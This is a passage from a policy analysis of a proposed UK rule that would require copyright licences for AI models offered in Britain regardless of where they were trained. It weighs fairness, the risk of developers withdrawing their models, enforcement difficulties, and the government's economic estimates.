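Supporters of these rules want developers in different countries to compete on equal terms. Suppose one company trains an image generator in London and another trains a similar one in Virginia, and both sell to designers in Leeds. The London company needs licences for the photographs it copies. The Virginia company may not need any if American courts accept its fair use defence, which would put the London company at a disadvantage in its own market.

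Developers can escape that disadvantage by moving their training abroad, but this is easier for large companies. The UK government accepts that small firms may struggle to benefit from foreign law because they lack the resources to research it and make sure they comply. A rule based on supply would remove the benefit of moving, since the London company would need the same licences wherever it trained.

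A disclosure rule limited to training in the UK would also achieve very little. The government is not aware of any frontier model (one of the most advanced) trained in a UK data centre. Matthew Sinclair, a technology industry representative, told the Lords committee that nobody would fill in British disclosure forms because nobody trains models in the UK. He meant this as a warning about the limits of British regulation, but it is also a good reason to apply any disclosure rule to models trained abroad.

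Under Option 1, copyright owners would no longer have to prove where the copying happened, which Getty could not do. Getty would have needed to show only that Stability copied the photographs without a licence and offered the model in the UK.

The principle also has some precedent in copyright law. Under section 27(3) of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, British courts apply UK standards to imported goods made lawfully abroad. Owen Meredith, chief executive of the News Media Association, made a similar comparison when he told the Lords committee that anyone selling physical goods in the UK must meet UK standards. But a faulty car endangers its buyer, whereas a model trained without licences may work well for its user, so the copyright case depends on fairness to the people whose work went into the model.

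The government could also put developers on more equal terms by relaxing the law for training in London, as many AI companies want, so the argument for equal treatment does not by itself justify stricter UK rules for foreign developers. Supporters of Option 1 also have to show that developers should pay for the works they train on, which is what the two industries mostly disagree about.

### The case against

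The most serious objection is that developers might withhold their models from the UK. Meta told the Lords committee that companies would be less willing to release models in countries with burdensome disclosure rules. In 2024 it cancelled the release of one of its Llama models in the EU, saying that European regulation was unpredictable.

Even a delay in getting new AI models could matter to British firms. Guy Gadney, who runs the British creative technology company Charismatic.ai, told the committee that foreign competitors often get leading models weeks earlier, and that two weeks is a long time in this business. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner for creators' rights, said he would be "perfectly fine" with deterring an AI company that had stolen other people's work.

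The UK government acknowledges in its impact assessment that developers have not withdrawn from the EU in response to the AI Act's transparency requirements. This suggests that the UK could adopt a similar disclosure rule without losing many models. It is much weaker evidence of how developers would respond to Option 1, because publishing a summary of training data costs far less than licensing all of it.

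Licensing would be especially difficult for models that already exist. Nobody has a list of who owns the copyright in each picture in the LAION dataset, for example. A developer that had trained on it would have to trace millions of owners, retrain the model on a smaller collection or leave the UK. The government thinks it may not be feasible for developers to disclose every copyright work they used.

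The rule would also penalise companies for copying that was lawful in the country where they did it. Even if an American court decided that a company's training was fair use, the company would still need British licences to serve British customers. If every country adopted such a rule, a developer selling worldwide would have to train under the world's strictest copyright law. The British rule could not make the training unlawful in America, but it might have a similar effect in practice if the UK market were valuable enough.

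Trapova doubted that copyright was the right tool for dealing with models trained abroad. She suggested that a country could instead treat unlicensed training abroad as unfair competition, because it gives a company an advantage over rivals that paid for licences. She called the idea "ambitious" for the UK, which has no general law against unfair competition.

Enforcement would remain a problem even if the place of training no longer mattered. A photographer would have to prove that the developer used her picture, and a developer that kept poor records might not know whether it had. A regulator could fine a company that runs a hosted service or order it to stop serving British customers, but neither step would remove model weights that people had already downloaded.

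British companies that build on foreign models could also suffer. A start-up in Bristol might fine-tune an American model using only pictures it had licensed. The start-up could lose the basis of its product if the American developer withdrew the model, or face higher prices if the developer bought licences instead.

The Centre for Regulation of the Creative Economy at the University of Glasgow proposed a compromise in response to the consultation. Developers could use works more freely for research and development, but would have to obtain licences and disclose their data before entering the market. India's government has considered letting developers train on any work they had lawfully accessed and requiring them to pay royalties once they commercialised the model. Developers would not have to negotiate with each owner, but it would be difficult to set a rate that both developers and owners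 considered fair.

### What the economic estimates show

The UK government did not put a monetary value on the costs and benefits of Option 1, because it thought the evidence was incomplete and the international situation was changing too quickly. The large figures in the impact assessment describe the sectors and activities that the option might affect, not how much the UK would lose.

- The development of frontier models contributed about £2 billion to the UK economy in 2024. This was work such as system design, not training in British data centres.
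- The whole AI sector could contribute between £20 billion and £90 billion in 2030. The government started from the sector's contribution of about £12 billion in 2024 and assumed annual growth of between 10% and 40%, based on earlier technologies with many uses.
- The use of AI across the economy could add between £55 billion and £140 billion in 2030. This range comes from an estimate by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, that AI could raise UK productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points.

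The UK would lose the whole £55 billion to £140 billion only if businesses stopped gaining anything from AI. Option 1 would not cause that on its own, because some developers would buy licences and businesses could switch to other models. The government did not estimate how many developers would leave or how much worse the remaining models would be. One think tank, the Centre for British Progress, predicted that full licensing would greatly reduce the use of AI in the UK, but another, the Social Market Foundation, expected businesses to keep adopting AI whatever the UK did about copyright.

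There is no reliable figure for the benefits either. The creative industries contributed £146 billion to the economy in 2024, but £62 billion of that came from software and computer services, which include AI companies. The government could not predict how much more developers would pay for licences under Option 1, how much of the money would go to British copyright owners or how much would reach individual photographers.

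The global market for AI training data was worth about £2.2 billion in 2024, or roughly 1% of total investment in AI. Because many companies use works without paying for them, this figure does not show what licensing everything would cost or whether developers could afford it.

A developer deciding whether to stay in the UK would compare the cost of licences with its profits from British customers. Suppose licences for a model would cost £300 million and the developer expects to earn £200 million in the UK over the model's life. If only the UK requires licences, the developer saves money by leaving. If the United States and the EU require them too, the developer has to buy most of them anyway, so staying in the UK costs little extra. Option 1 would therefore be riskiest if the UK acted alone. If larger markets acted first, the risk would be much smaller, but British copyright owners would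 also gain much less additional income, because developers would already be paying for many of the same works.
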